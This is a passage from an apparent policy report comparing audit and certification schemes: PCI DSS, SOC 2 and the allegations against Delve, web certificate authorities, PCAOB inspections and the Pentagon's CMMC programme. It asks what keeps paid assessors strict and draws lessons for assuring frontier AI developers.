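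Even that calculation makes the claim look stronger than it is, because forensic investigators search a breached company far more thoroughly than an assessor does. They work backwards from a known theft and need to find only one missing control among hundreds. After a successful attack they will usually find one, since the standard includes broad duties to maintain secure systems and monitor access. Treating the breach itself as a sign of non-compliance makes the claim impossible to disprove.

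There is better evidence that the controls matter. Verizon reported in 2018 that only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed card breach were meeting the requirement to track and monitor access when they were breached, according to eWeek. At the 2023 interim checks, 60.3% of companies met it in full. The figures come from different years and different kinds of investigation, so the true gap may be smaller. But a gap this large suggests that breached companies were worse at monitoring and that the requirement is useful.

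The claim protects the standard's reputation at the expense of the certificate's. If every breached company was non-compliant, either assessors passed companies that should have failed, as Merrick alleged about CardSystems, or companies fell out of compliance soon after passing. In both cases, the pass was of little use to the parties relying on it. The claim also makes the standard harder to improve, because a council that blames every breach on non-compliance may not look for gaps in its own requirements, such as the one that allowed Heartland's internal traffic to go unencrypted.

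### The FTC's questions to nine assessors

In March 2016 the FTC ordered nine assessors, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and SecurityMetrics, to explain how they worked. Francis notes in a commentary on the orders that the FTC's settlement with the hotel company Wyndham required compliance with PCI DSS and yearly independent audits to confirm it. The agency therefore had a stake in the assessors' answers, because it was relying on paid assessors to police a company it had taken to court.

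Each firm had 45 days to reply. Alston & Bird's *FTC Announces Study of PCI DSS Assessment Companies* lists some of the questions, which covered how many assessments a firm made each year, what percentage of clients it found compliant and how much it earned from the work. Each firm also had to hand over at least two assessments from 2015.

Comparing the nine assessors' pass rates and sample reports could have shown which firms deserved a closer look, although an assessor that passes nearly everyone may have well-prepared clients. The FTC described the exercise as a study and did not accuse the nine of wrongdoing. It does not appear to have published its findings, so merchants and banks still cannot compare assessors in this way.

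### The case for the scheme, and how much of it applies to AI

PCI DSS sets the same minimum requirements for every business that takes cards. Before it, Visa and Mastercard each had their own rules, and a processor could not be sure that meeting one set would satisfy the other. Verizon's figures suggest that most assessed companies meet most of the requirements, even between assessments. Without the standard, many would probably have done less, though nobody can observe how many breaches there would have been.

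AI has only part of such a minimum. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor AIUC-1 specifies how well a frontier developer must protect its models from theft, or what a model must be unable to do before it can be released.

The scheme's penalties also have force because a shop that cannot take Visa or Mastercard loses much of its trade. A lenient pass offers limited protection, because after a breach the brands can still demand payment and investigators will probably find that the merchant was non-compliant. A sensible merchant therefore has a reason to want a thorough assessment, but that reason is weaker for a manager who has to produce a pass this year and may have left before the next breach. The penalties also put little pressure on the assessor. Heartland paid the brands about $100 million, while the claims against assessors depended on long and uncertain lawsuits.

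No private body has that kind of power over frontier developers. Large business customers can refuse to buy from a developer that lacks a certificate, but they usually want assurance about the product they are buying and may not ask about unreleased models. The companies that supply computing power could in theory demand an assessment as a condition of service, but several of them train frontier models themselves or have invested in companies that do.

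Perhaps the best argument for PCI DSS is that the card brands that own it want it to work. They earn money when people use cards, and widespread fraud would put people off. The banks that issue cards see fraud every day and can often trace it to the shop where all the stolen cards were used. With this information, a standard setter can find out within months that a safeguard is failing. In terms of the honesty condition, a failure is likely to come to light, although it remains hard to prove that the assessor was at fault.

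But the brands do not bear most of the losses, because their contracts pass the cost to acquirers and merchants. The brands may therefore be tempted to ask merchants for more safeguards when they and the issuing banks could make the cards harder to copy. At the time of the Target breach, most American cards still relied on magnetic stripes, which criminals could copy using stolen data, although chip cards were already common in Europe.

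No organisation in frontier AI has both a financial interest in preventing losses across the whole market and the power to impose a standard, as the card brands do. Everyday faults in AI products are the closest equivalent to card fraud, because they could produce enough claims for an insurer such as Beazley to learn which safeguards work and require them. The theft of a frontier model, or its use in a major attack, would be too rare for insurers to learn this from claims, and most of the losses could fall on people who have no contract with the developer, its assessor or its insurer.

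## What happened when software firms bought SOC 2 reports?

A software company buys a SOC 2 report because its business customers ask for one. SOC 2 has no equivalent of the card brands, so each customer decides what to do with the report. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that helped companies obtain these reports, of faking them for hundreds of clients (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The company denies this, and no court or accountancy board appears to have ruled on it.

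### What a SOC 2 report contains

The AICPA publishes criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. The company chooses which headings the report will cover and lists the controls it claims meet the criteria. Two rival firms can therefore both have SOC 2 reports even though an accountant looked at the privacy safeguards of only one.

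A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, which was typically three months for Delve's clients. Suppose a company says it closes the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant might read the procedure and look at one example. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would pick a sample from the list of everyone who left during the period and compare their leaving dates with the login records. If two people in the sample kept their access for a month, the report should record an exception.

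The company writes a description of its systems and signs a statement that it is accurate. The accountant must write the tests, the results and the opinion. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains that state law reserves this kind of opinion for licensed certified public accountants (CPAs). Pawlicki says the opinion offers the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, but she objects to "certification" badges because they imply that every company's accountant checked the same things.

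### From SAS 70 to a condition of sale

SOC 2 grew out of SAS 70, an American auditing standard from 1992. A company that outsourced its payroll had to satisfy its own auditors that the payroll firm's controls were sound. Under SAS 70, the payroll firm could hire one accountant to write a report that all its customers' auditors could use. Data centres and software firms later advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", as if the report proved good security. In 2011 the AICPA introduced SOC 1 for controls that affect customers' financial reports and SOC 2 for security and the other four subjects.

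Large buyers now often ask for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, compliance with standards such as SOC 2 can decide whether a supplier wins a bid. The compliance company Scytale sent an LED truck around New York's Tech Week to remind founders that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). An advertisement is poor evidence of how many deals depend on the report, but Scytale evidently expected founders to recognise the problem. A founder in that position needs the report quickly and may not care what it reveals.

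### How compliance platforms changed the work

Preparing for a SOC 2 audit used to mean collecting dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Compliance-automation platforms connect to a company's systems, gather much of this evidence automatically and show it to the accountant on a dashboard. In *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), accountants acknowledge that this saves time but complain that some of the dozens of vendors promise results within weeks or even hours. Most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of accountants, often small firms, and send customers to them.

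These referrals make the client-pays model worse. Suppose an accounting firm makes a profit of $1,000 on each report and a platform sends it 300 clients a year (both figures are invented). Without the platform, the firm risks losing $1,000 a year if it gives one client an unfavorable report. If the platform would respond by sending all its clients elsewhere, the firm risks losing $300,000 a year. This makes g in the honesty condition 300 times as large, even though no single client matters much to the firm.

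Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about other terms in their contracts with platforms. A platform may set the audit fee as part of a package, fix the deadline, sit in on discussions between auditor and client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. Some platforms advertise a "100% pass rate", which an accountant cannot honestly promise before doing the tests.

According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 and came down to $6,000 when the client threatened to go to a competitor. The lower price also included an audit for ISO 27001, the international standard for information security, and a 200-hour penetration test. DeepDelver also approached one of the audit firms and received a quote of less than $2,000 for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 together. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work on two audits. Staff in India may cost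 much less, but it is still hard to see how the price would cover careful testing.

### The allegations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator accepted it. Delve raised $32 million in July 2025, and its valuation reached $300 million. Its main selling point was that AI could make a company compliant in days.

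In late December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been public. Kaushik replied that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports, but he called the email's other claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid. DeepDelver, who worked for one of those clients, then analysed the files with people from other client companies.

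The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them and the same ungrammatical sentence about policies in 492. Some drafts already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion but still had blanks where the client was supposed to describe its business. Someone had apparently tested the system by typing "g" into nearly every field, which produced a draft auditor's report on a company called "g". IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that DeepDelver also alleges that conclusions existed before the observation periods ended.

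The shared sentences about security are fairly weak evidence, because companies that buy the same product may well adopt the same controls. The test results are harder to explain innocently. All 259 Type 2 reports recorded that the company had no security incidents, no significant changes in staff roles and no departing customers during the period. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 kept theirs would be only about 7%. If security incidents and significant staff changes were equally unlikely, and all three events were independent, the chance that no company had any of them would be about 0.04%. The sentence about incidents was also missing the same word in every report.

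DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients went through two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both operated from India behind American mailbox addresses. A Gradient director offered to arrange both audits and said that one colleague would manage them. DeepDelver found the same person listed as the auditor on Delve's platform and alleges that this person was not a CPA. Development Corporate, a consultancy, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve. It also describes a recording in which the chief executive of a compliance platform questions whether the platform's audit partner reviewed any evidence, and seems comfortable with this because the auditor would be liable.

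### Delve's defence

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, argues that Delve only provides software. It says that customers choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network, and that licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard controls and to templates supplied by the auditors. It describes the ready-made board minutes as starting points for customers to edit.

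In April, Kaushik conceded in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company "fell short" of its own standard as it grew. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests, and stopped all automation related to audit work. Kaushik also accused an attacker of buying Delve's product under false pretences, stealing its audit spreadsheet and using it in a smear campaign. If so, the leak may have been criminal, but Kaushik's account also confirms that the spreadsheet was Delve's.

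| Point in dispute | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What Delve accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the reports | Delve wrote the auditors' tests and opinions | Auditors supplied the templates and issued the final reports | Customers received a draft before the auditors tested the controls |
| Whether auditors tested anything | They signed what Delve gave them | Licensed auditors tested independently | Some audit firms did not meet Delve's standards |
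| Evidence | Delve supplied invented minutes and risk assessments | These were templates to edit | Delve had to make it clearer that they were only starting points |

The dispute is over whether auditors tested the companies' controls between the draft report and the signed one. If they did, the final reports should differ from the drafts, at least where a company had lost a customer or changed its staff. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of one client, Ziina, and found that only the auditor's digital signature was new. DeepDelver says the same was true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. Anyone with a client's final report could repeat the comparison, and a state board could go further by demanding the auditor's working papers.

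DeepDelver is not a neutral source, and some of the post's claims go beyond the evidence, such as the inference from an email address that a particular executive knew about the fraud. DeepDelver also admits, against their own interest, that their company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, sent customers false answers based on those policies and kept quiet.

### What happened next

Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar said the two had "parted ways", but Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed it had asked Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* reports that Insight Partners, which had led the $32 million investment, deleted posts about it and then restored the main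 one. According to bsykes's *The Delve Scandal*, the coding company Lovable, which Delve had used in its sales pitches, said it had moved to a competitor in late 2025. These decisions show that business partners lost confidence in Delve, but they do not establish fraud.

The AICPA said on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into the allegations. It can discipline its own members, and it promised to refer unlicensed firms to state boards where appropriate. It does not appear to have announced any result.

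At least one lawsuit names Delve. In late March, Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed a large data breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the attackers got in through BerriAI's LiteLLM software. According to an article on ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, Delve had certified BerriAI's compliance, and one of the people whose data Mercor held sued Mercor, BerriAI and Delve. Another early suit, listed by Compliance Hub, names only Mercor.

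To win against Delve, the plaintiff would probably have to show that an honest audit would have led BerriAI to fix the weakness. A person who has never seen a SOC 2 report will also find it hard to argue that they relied on one, whereas Merrick Bank could argue that it had relied on the Savvis report.

### The checks that should have caught it

If DeepDelver's allegations are true, the auditors signed hundreds of worthless reports before anyone exposed them, even though state boards, other accountants and customers all had some chance to notice.

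#### State licensing

A state board can take away an accountant's licence, a serious threat to a CPA but less so to someone who never had a licence. Boards also need to hear about bad work, and NASBA, their national association, explains in *State Board Collaboration with Federal Agencies* that they often build on enforcement cases from federal bodies such as the tax authority and the securities regulator. Those federal bodies would not normally see a SOC 2 report on a private software company. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, finds it unclear who is responsible for checking these reports when the companies relying on them are private.

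Even an active board may not get the information it needs. The New York State Education Department (NYSED) oversees the state's accountants. Its peer review committee received only limited information from the body that runs peer review for most New York firms, so the committee's staff had to find other sources (NYSED, 2026). Earlier NYSED papers (2025) record that some firms expelled from peer review were not listed as expelled in the database that state boards use.

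#### Peer review

In peer review, accountants from one firm examine a sample of another firm's work, normally every three years. The reviewed firm usually chooses and pays the reviewer, so the client-pays model applies here too. The reviewer reads working papers and interviews staff, and AICPA rules require the sample to include SOC 2 work if the firm does any. But the reviewer does not repeat the firm's tests of its clients' systems, and a firm that never enrolled gets no review.

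Reviewers could also miss copied reports because they often looked at only one, and a template filled in with a company's name can look respectable until it is compared with a second copy. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which competes with the cheaper firms, told the Journal of Accountancy that any five reports from some of those firms would be identical except for the client's logo.

The AICPA has since told reviewers to make this comparison. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an alert in May 2026 warned that a single SOC 2 file is often insufficient. Reviewers should find out how the firm uses platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If they see signs of trouble, they may select several reports, often about five, from different partners, and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments,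 sample sizes and tests are identical, the work is "nonconforming", and the firm may have to change its procedures or pay an outsider to review completed reports. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting on 1 June. Experts also re-check some of the reviewers' conclusions.

This should make crude copying much easier to catch. Suppose a firm copies 30% of its reports from one template and does the rest properly. A reviewer who reads one report has nothing to compare it with, while one who reads five has about a 47% chance of picking at least two copies. If the firm copies every report, any two will show the copying. But a language model can write 300 reports in different words, so comparing texts will probably become less useful. The hours an accountant spent on each client are harder to disguise, and AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists them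 as a risk factor.

#### Customers

Customers receive the report before they sign a contract, so they are in the best position to ask questions. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large companies never opened the report and just ticked a box. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company had no penetration test to show, and it lost several deals while stuck in these security reviews.

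A careful reader can also find contradictions within one report. DeepDelver points to the report on Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company. Duos Edge wrote in its description that the report covered all five subjects, but the auditor's list of tests covered only security, so a customer had to read both parts to notice.

Confidentiality makes copying harder for customers to spot. SOC 2 reports are meant for readers who know enough about the system to understand them, and they can contain network diagrams that would help an attacker. Each customer therefore tends to see one supplier's report at a time. DeepDelver could compare 494 reports only because of the leak. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, warns buyers against treating SOC 2 as a box to tick, but even a buyer who reads every page might not recognise a template.

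### Did SOC 2 itself fail?

Pawlicki argues that most software companies hire credible accountants who do the work properly, and that media coverage of the fraud allegations makes people forget this. This may be true, but the AICPA represents those accountants, and Pawlicki gives no figures. Nobody publishes the share of SOC 2 reports that would hold up if examined again, so the problem could be smaller or larger than people think.

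The better defence is that the conduct DeepDelver describes would break the AICPA's rules, which require an accountant to examine the evidence before writing the results. DeepDelver's company had laptops without disk encryption and had no penetration test, and a competent auditor who checked for either would have found it missing. At Heartland, by contrast, PCI DSS did not require the missing encryption, so the standard was partly at fault.

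The design of SOC 2 still made abuse easier, because a company that can choose the scope and controls can choose ones that a platform already has on file. The AICPA is considering a "SOC Quality Center" whose members could display a badge, according to the Journal of Accountancy. That would help customers only if somebody checked the members' work more thoroughly than peer review does now.

### What the card brands have that SOC 2 lacks

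Banks and card brands see reports from many merchants and can match them with fraud, while SOC 2 reports are scattered among thousands of customers. If a supplier with a clean report loses data, each customer bears its own loss, and nobody routinely collects these cases to see which accountants signed the reports. The next customer might therefore be unable to tell an accountant whose clients suffered ten breaches in a year from one whose clients suffered none.

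The AICPA is the only body with a view of the whole market, but it does not pay when a supplier loses customers' data. It wants to protect the reputation of SOC 2 and of the profession, which gave it a reason to respond to the Delve allegations. But a scandal does little damage to that reputation until it becomes public, whereas fraud costs the banks money even if it stays private.

Customers could make up for some of this by reading reports more carefully, but they have little reason to. A thorough reading takes time and may delay a purchase that colleagues want, and if a breach follows, the employee who approved the supplier can cite the report in their defense. A large buyer with hundreds of suppliers could compare the reports it already holds, which would take little work and expose the kind of copying that DeepDelver alleges.

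## Where have paid assessors been kept strict, and how?

Customers who receive SOC 2 reports seldom compare them, and no customer can put a careless accountant out of business. In the three schemes below, the assessed company also pays the assessor, but an outside party can punish careless work or false claims. Browser makers decide which web certificates to trust, and a public board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. American defence contractors that exaggerate their cybersecurity can face a fraud case.

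### Web certificates

A web certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real google.com and not a copy. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Each browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, known as a root store, and warns the user if a site's certificate comes from anyone else. An authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority puts every site at risk.

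To stay on a browser's trusted list, a certificate authority must follow published rules and pay an auditor, often an accounting firm, to check that it does. The browser makers receive the audit reports but decide for themselves which authorities to trust, and an authority that the main browsers reject has almost nothing left to sell.

#### DigiNotar

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar had passed its audits when a hacker broke into it in the summer of 2011. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that the attack produced 531 fraudulent certificates, including one that worked for every address ending in google.com. Anyone who held that certificate and controlled a victim's internet connection could pose as Google and read the victim's email. The attack may have compromised up to 300,000 users in Iran.

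The security firm Fox-IT found that DigiNotar lacked basic security controls, and traced the hacker's activity back to June, nearly three months before anyone revoked the Google certificate. Fox-IT's final report for the Dutch interior ministry, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), showed that the attacker had complete control of all eight servers that issued certificates, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*.

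Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt. The penalty was severe, but it came after the damage and did not affect the auditor that had passed DigiNotar. Browser makers also had no complete public record of issued certificates to search, so the attacker may have issued some that nobody has identified, according to Threatpost.

#### Public logs

Under Google's Certificate Transparency project, certificate authorities submit each new website certificate to public logs, which return signed receipts showing when they received it. A browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without receipts. Each log update includes a cryptographic summary of all earlier entries, so anyone who compares two summaries can detect a deletion. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

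If such a system had existed in 2011, DigiNotar's attacker would have had to publish the false Google certificate or be left with one that browsers rejected. In the honesty condition, the logs raise p, the chance that a failure comes to light, without anyone having to trust an auditor. But someone still has to check the logs, and a small charity probably doesn't watch for certificates in its own name as Google does. The logs also contain only certificates, so they don't show that an authority has weak servers until somebody exploits the weakness.

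#### WoSign and its auditor

In 2016 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, investigated the Chinese certificate authority WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom. Browsers were phasing out certificates that relied on SHA-1, an ageing method of computing the short summary that an authority signs. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had backdated new certificates to get around the phase-out. A browser cannot detect backdating from the certificate alone, because the authority writes the date.

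However, a log records when it receives each certificate, regardless of the date the issuer put on it. The Register (2016) describes a certificate that StartCom issued for Tyro, an Australian payments company. It appeared in a log in June 2016, and Mozilla believed StartCom had backdated it. A late entry does not prove fraud, since people can submit old certificates to a log, but this one gave outsiders a reason to ask why nobody had logged the certificate earlier.

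Mozilla decided to reject certificates the two companies issued after 21 October 2016, and to let them reapply from June 2017 if they changed their operations and audits, according to the PKI Consortium (2016), an industry association. Google (2016) took similar steps in Chrome and planned to end the remaining exceptions in later versions.

Mozilla also blamed the auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY), which it said had "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected". It stopped accepting audits from that office, a decision recorded in wthayer's *Ernst & Young Hong Kong*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker. Mozilla relied on the audits and could disqualify the auditor itself, whereas a bank that distrusts an assessor in the payment card scheme can complain to the council and wait. The penalty was narrow, because it did not cover EY's other offices and certificate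 audits were probably a small part of the Hong Kong office's income.

#### Removals since then

Browser makers still remove certificate authorities, and no longer only after a serious failure. In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. The change applied to certificates issued after 31 July 2025, according to *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*, a post on the web security blog Unmitigated Risk. Google cited a pattern of concerning behaviour over the previous year. Its policy requires an authority to offer Chrome's users more value than risk, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*. An authority can fail that test by handling small mistakes badly, even if no user has been harmed.

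Browser makers also find faults themselves. On 10 July 2026 Chrome's staff told the certificate authority Firmaprofesional that some of its certificates broke a Chrome rule on keeping website certificates separate from other kinds. The authority then filed a public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), in Mozilla's tracker, where competitors and researchers can question its explanation.

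The number of removals is a poor measure of misconduct, though. Mozilla removed or restricted several authorities' root certificates in April 2026, but *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026) describes the changes as routine maintenance, such as retiring old certificates and meeting authorities' requests.

The browser makers' power to remove certificate authorities has two weaknesses. Removing a large authority would break many websites and annoy the browser's users, so the threat is more credible against a small one. Even with WoSign and StartCom, Mozilla and Google spared many existing certificates to limit the disruption. Google also runs a certificate authority, so when it removes another one it is judging a competitor.

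### Auditors of listed companies

The post-Enron Sarbanes–Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board inspects the auditors' work and can discipline them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, oversees the board.

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit 100 or more listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Six firms currently fall into the annual group, including the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80% of the value of the listed market. Inspectors select some of a firm's audits and examine the working papers to see whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. If it did not, they record a "Part I.A" deficiency. For example, an auditor might have accepted a company's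 estimate of what its customers owed without testing the figures behind it.

The PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest report on Deloitte that a deficiency concerns the audit and does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB publishes a report on every inspection but leaves out the names of the audited companies. It also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then. In September 2026 it published criticisms it had withheld from two earlier reports because they had not been dealt with in time.

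Inspection changes the honesty condition because an auditor's work can be checked even if the client never collapses. Suppose a firm audits 800 listed companies (an invented figure) and inspectors open 64 of the files. A careless audit then has an 8% chance of being inspected. The penalty is much smaller than after a public scandal, though, because a firm rarely loses much business over one more deficiency in a report that does not name the client.

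#### What the deficiency rates show

PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in both 2022 and 2023, about two decades after the board began its work. The rate fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, a 2026 commentary on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported rates of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

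Investors cannot work out from these numbers how many audits are bad. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which gives the audit profession's view, warns that inspectors focus on selected audits and areas of risk, so the results may not represent all of a firm's work or be comparable between years. The profession has an interest in playing down bad results, but the same limits apply to good results.

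It is even harder to say whether inspections improved audits, because the rates include no uninspected group for comparison. The Big Four are inspected every year and do better than most smaller firms, but their money and staff could explain that lead as well as frequent inspection could. BDO and Grant Thornton, the only other firms inspected every year, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits the PCAOB selected for inspection in 2025, so inspection does not guarantee good work.

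#### Did the auditors improve, or did the inspectors relax?

The fall to 8% came after a political attack on the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. The board's fines for auditing failures also dropped sharply, according to Jarvis (2026) in *SEC, PCAOB Auditor Enforcement Plummeted In 2025*.

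The CLS Blue Sky Blog commentary argues that the Big Four's results are too good to accept at face value. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The commentary puts the odds of the last drop happening by luck at 1 in 6,000, and the odds for the Big Four's overall fall at 1 in 14,000. The calculation cannot show whether audits improved, the files chosen were easier, or inspectors were more forgiving.

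The dates of the reports are also odd. A year earlier, all four carried the same date, but this time the board dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to challenge it, so one possible explanation, offered as speculation in the commentary, is that some of them persuaded the board to remove findings. The process is confidential by law, so the board could not explain the delay even if the reason were innocent.

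Some evidence suggests that the Big Four's audits did improve. Their deficiency rate had already fallen to 20% under the previous board, and inspectors still found deficiencies in a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking. Abroad, however, a survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found that the number of inspected audits with at least one finding had risen since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The Big Four probably did improve, but it would be unwise to attribute the whole fall from 20% to 8% to better auditing.

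The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so a company cannot punish a strict inspection by refusing to pay. But the board depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget. Anyone who wants a similar board for AI would have to deal with that weakness too.

### Cybersecurity at defence contractors

Since 2017, American defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow NIST security requirements. For eight years the Pentagon mostly let them report their own compliance. Its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all ten were breaking the rules, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

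The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check these claims. The first phase began in November 2025 and allowed contractors to assess themselves. From November 2026, many contractors with sensitive information would have needed a certificate from a paid outside assessor, generally valid for three years. The assessor would read policies and technical records, interview staff and test selected safeguards. For the most sensitive programmes, government staff would do the assessments.

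A private organisation, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessment firms. The programme's rules also bar an assessor from judging a contractor it helped prepare for assessment. Neither the payment card scheme nor AIUC-1 has a rule that strict.

#### The shortage of assessors

By late 2025 the programme had 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the Pentagon had not shown these were enough. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments before they became generally compulsory. MeriTalk reports that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed high costs, complex timetables and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity".

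*CMMC Bottleneck*, from ISI, a company that advises contractors, disputes that there was a shortage. It counts 125 certifications in February against a monthly capacity of 1,496, or about 8%. It attributes the gap to contractors who were not ready, and says assessors spent their time on advice and practice assessments instead. The capacity figure looks too high, however. If an assessment takes a team of three, 633 assessors make 211 teams, and each team would have to finish an assessment every three working days to reach 1,496 in a month.

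Both explanations can be partly right, and the ban on consulting connects them. An assessor that advises an unready contractor cannot assess that contractor later, so another firm has to be free to do the assessment. The ban protects independence but needs a larger pool of assessors to work well. A new AI scheme would face the same trade-off if only a few firms understood frontier models.

The Pentagon's other reason was cost. It estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment. Only $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration put the total cost at up to $594,000, but CSIS notes that much of the expense comes from meeting security requirements that have applied since 2017, rather than from the assessment itself.

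More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's consultation supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising, since the responses came from contractors, who would have had to pay for the assessments. In its response, the Cyber AB defended the programme's private, market-based model as "the converse of bureaucracy", but supported changes to reduce cost and duplicated paperwork. In late October the Pentagon's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

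#### Liability for false claims

Without compulsory outside checks, the Pentagon relies on self-assessment, some government spot-checks and the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a company that knowingly gives the government false information to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows about the false claim can bring the case and keep a share of the money. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a law firm's note to clients, warns contractors not to treat the pause as a reprieve.

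If a company has a $2 million contract and a court treats the whole amount as the government's loss, the company could owe $6 million. If a false report saves it the full $594,000, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only when the chance of being caught and losing in court is at least 10%. Whistleblowers raise that chance, because the staff who run the network know whether two-factor authentication is switched on and can report a lie without waiting for a break-in.

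The results so far are not encouraging. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubted their self-assessment scores even as those scores reached a record high. Some of the errors are probably honest, and the law punishes only companies that knew their claims were false, deliberately ignored the truth or were reckless about it. The liability also falls mainly on the contractor, so it gives a cautious contractor a reason to want an accurate assessment but does little to punish an assessor that misses a fault.

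The Pentagon stopped the CMMC programme before most contractors needed a certificate, so the programme provides almost no evidence about whether its assessors were strict. It does provide evidence that even a powerful customer may drop a strict check when it depends on the companies being checked. The Pentagon can refuse a contract to any company without a certificate, much as a browser maker can refuse to trust a certificate authority. But the Pentagon needs its suppliers more than Chrome needs a small certificate authority, and it suspended the check when it threatened to drive some suppliers away.

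### Which of these depend on visible failures?

Browser makers' power to withdraw trust from a certificate authority depends most on the public logs of certificates. Before these logs existed, a false certificate was discovered only if somebody noticed it in use. The logs made each certificate visible as soon as an authority issued it. Certificates can be published this way because a website has to show its certificate to every visitor anyway. A frontier AI developer's internal safeguards are not already public, and publishing them in full could help an attacker.

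Liability for false claims comes second. It can work without a break-in, but only if someone who knows the truth comes forward or a government check finds the problem. It works best for plain facts that many employees know. If only three people at a company understand whether a safeguard works, and all three wrongly believe it does, none of them will report the problem.

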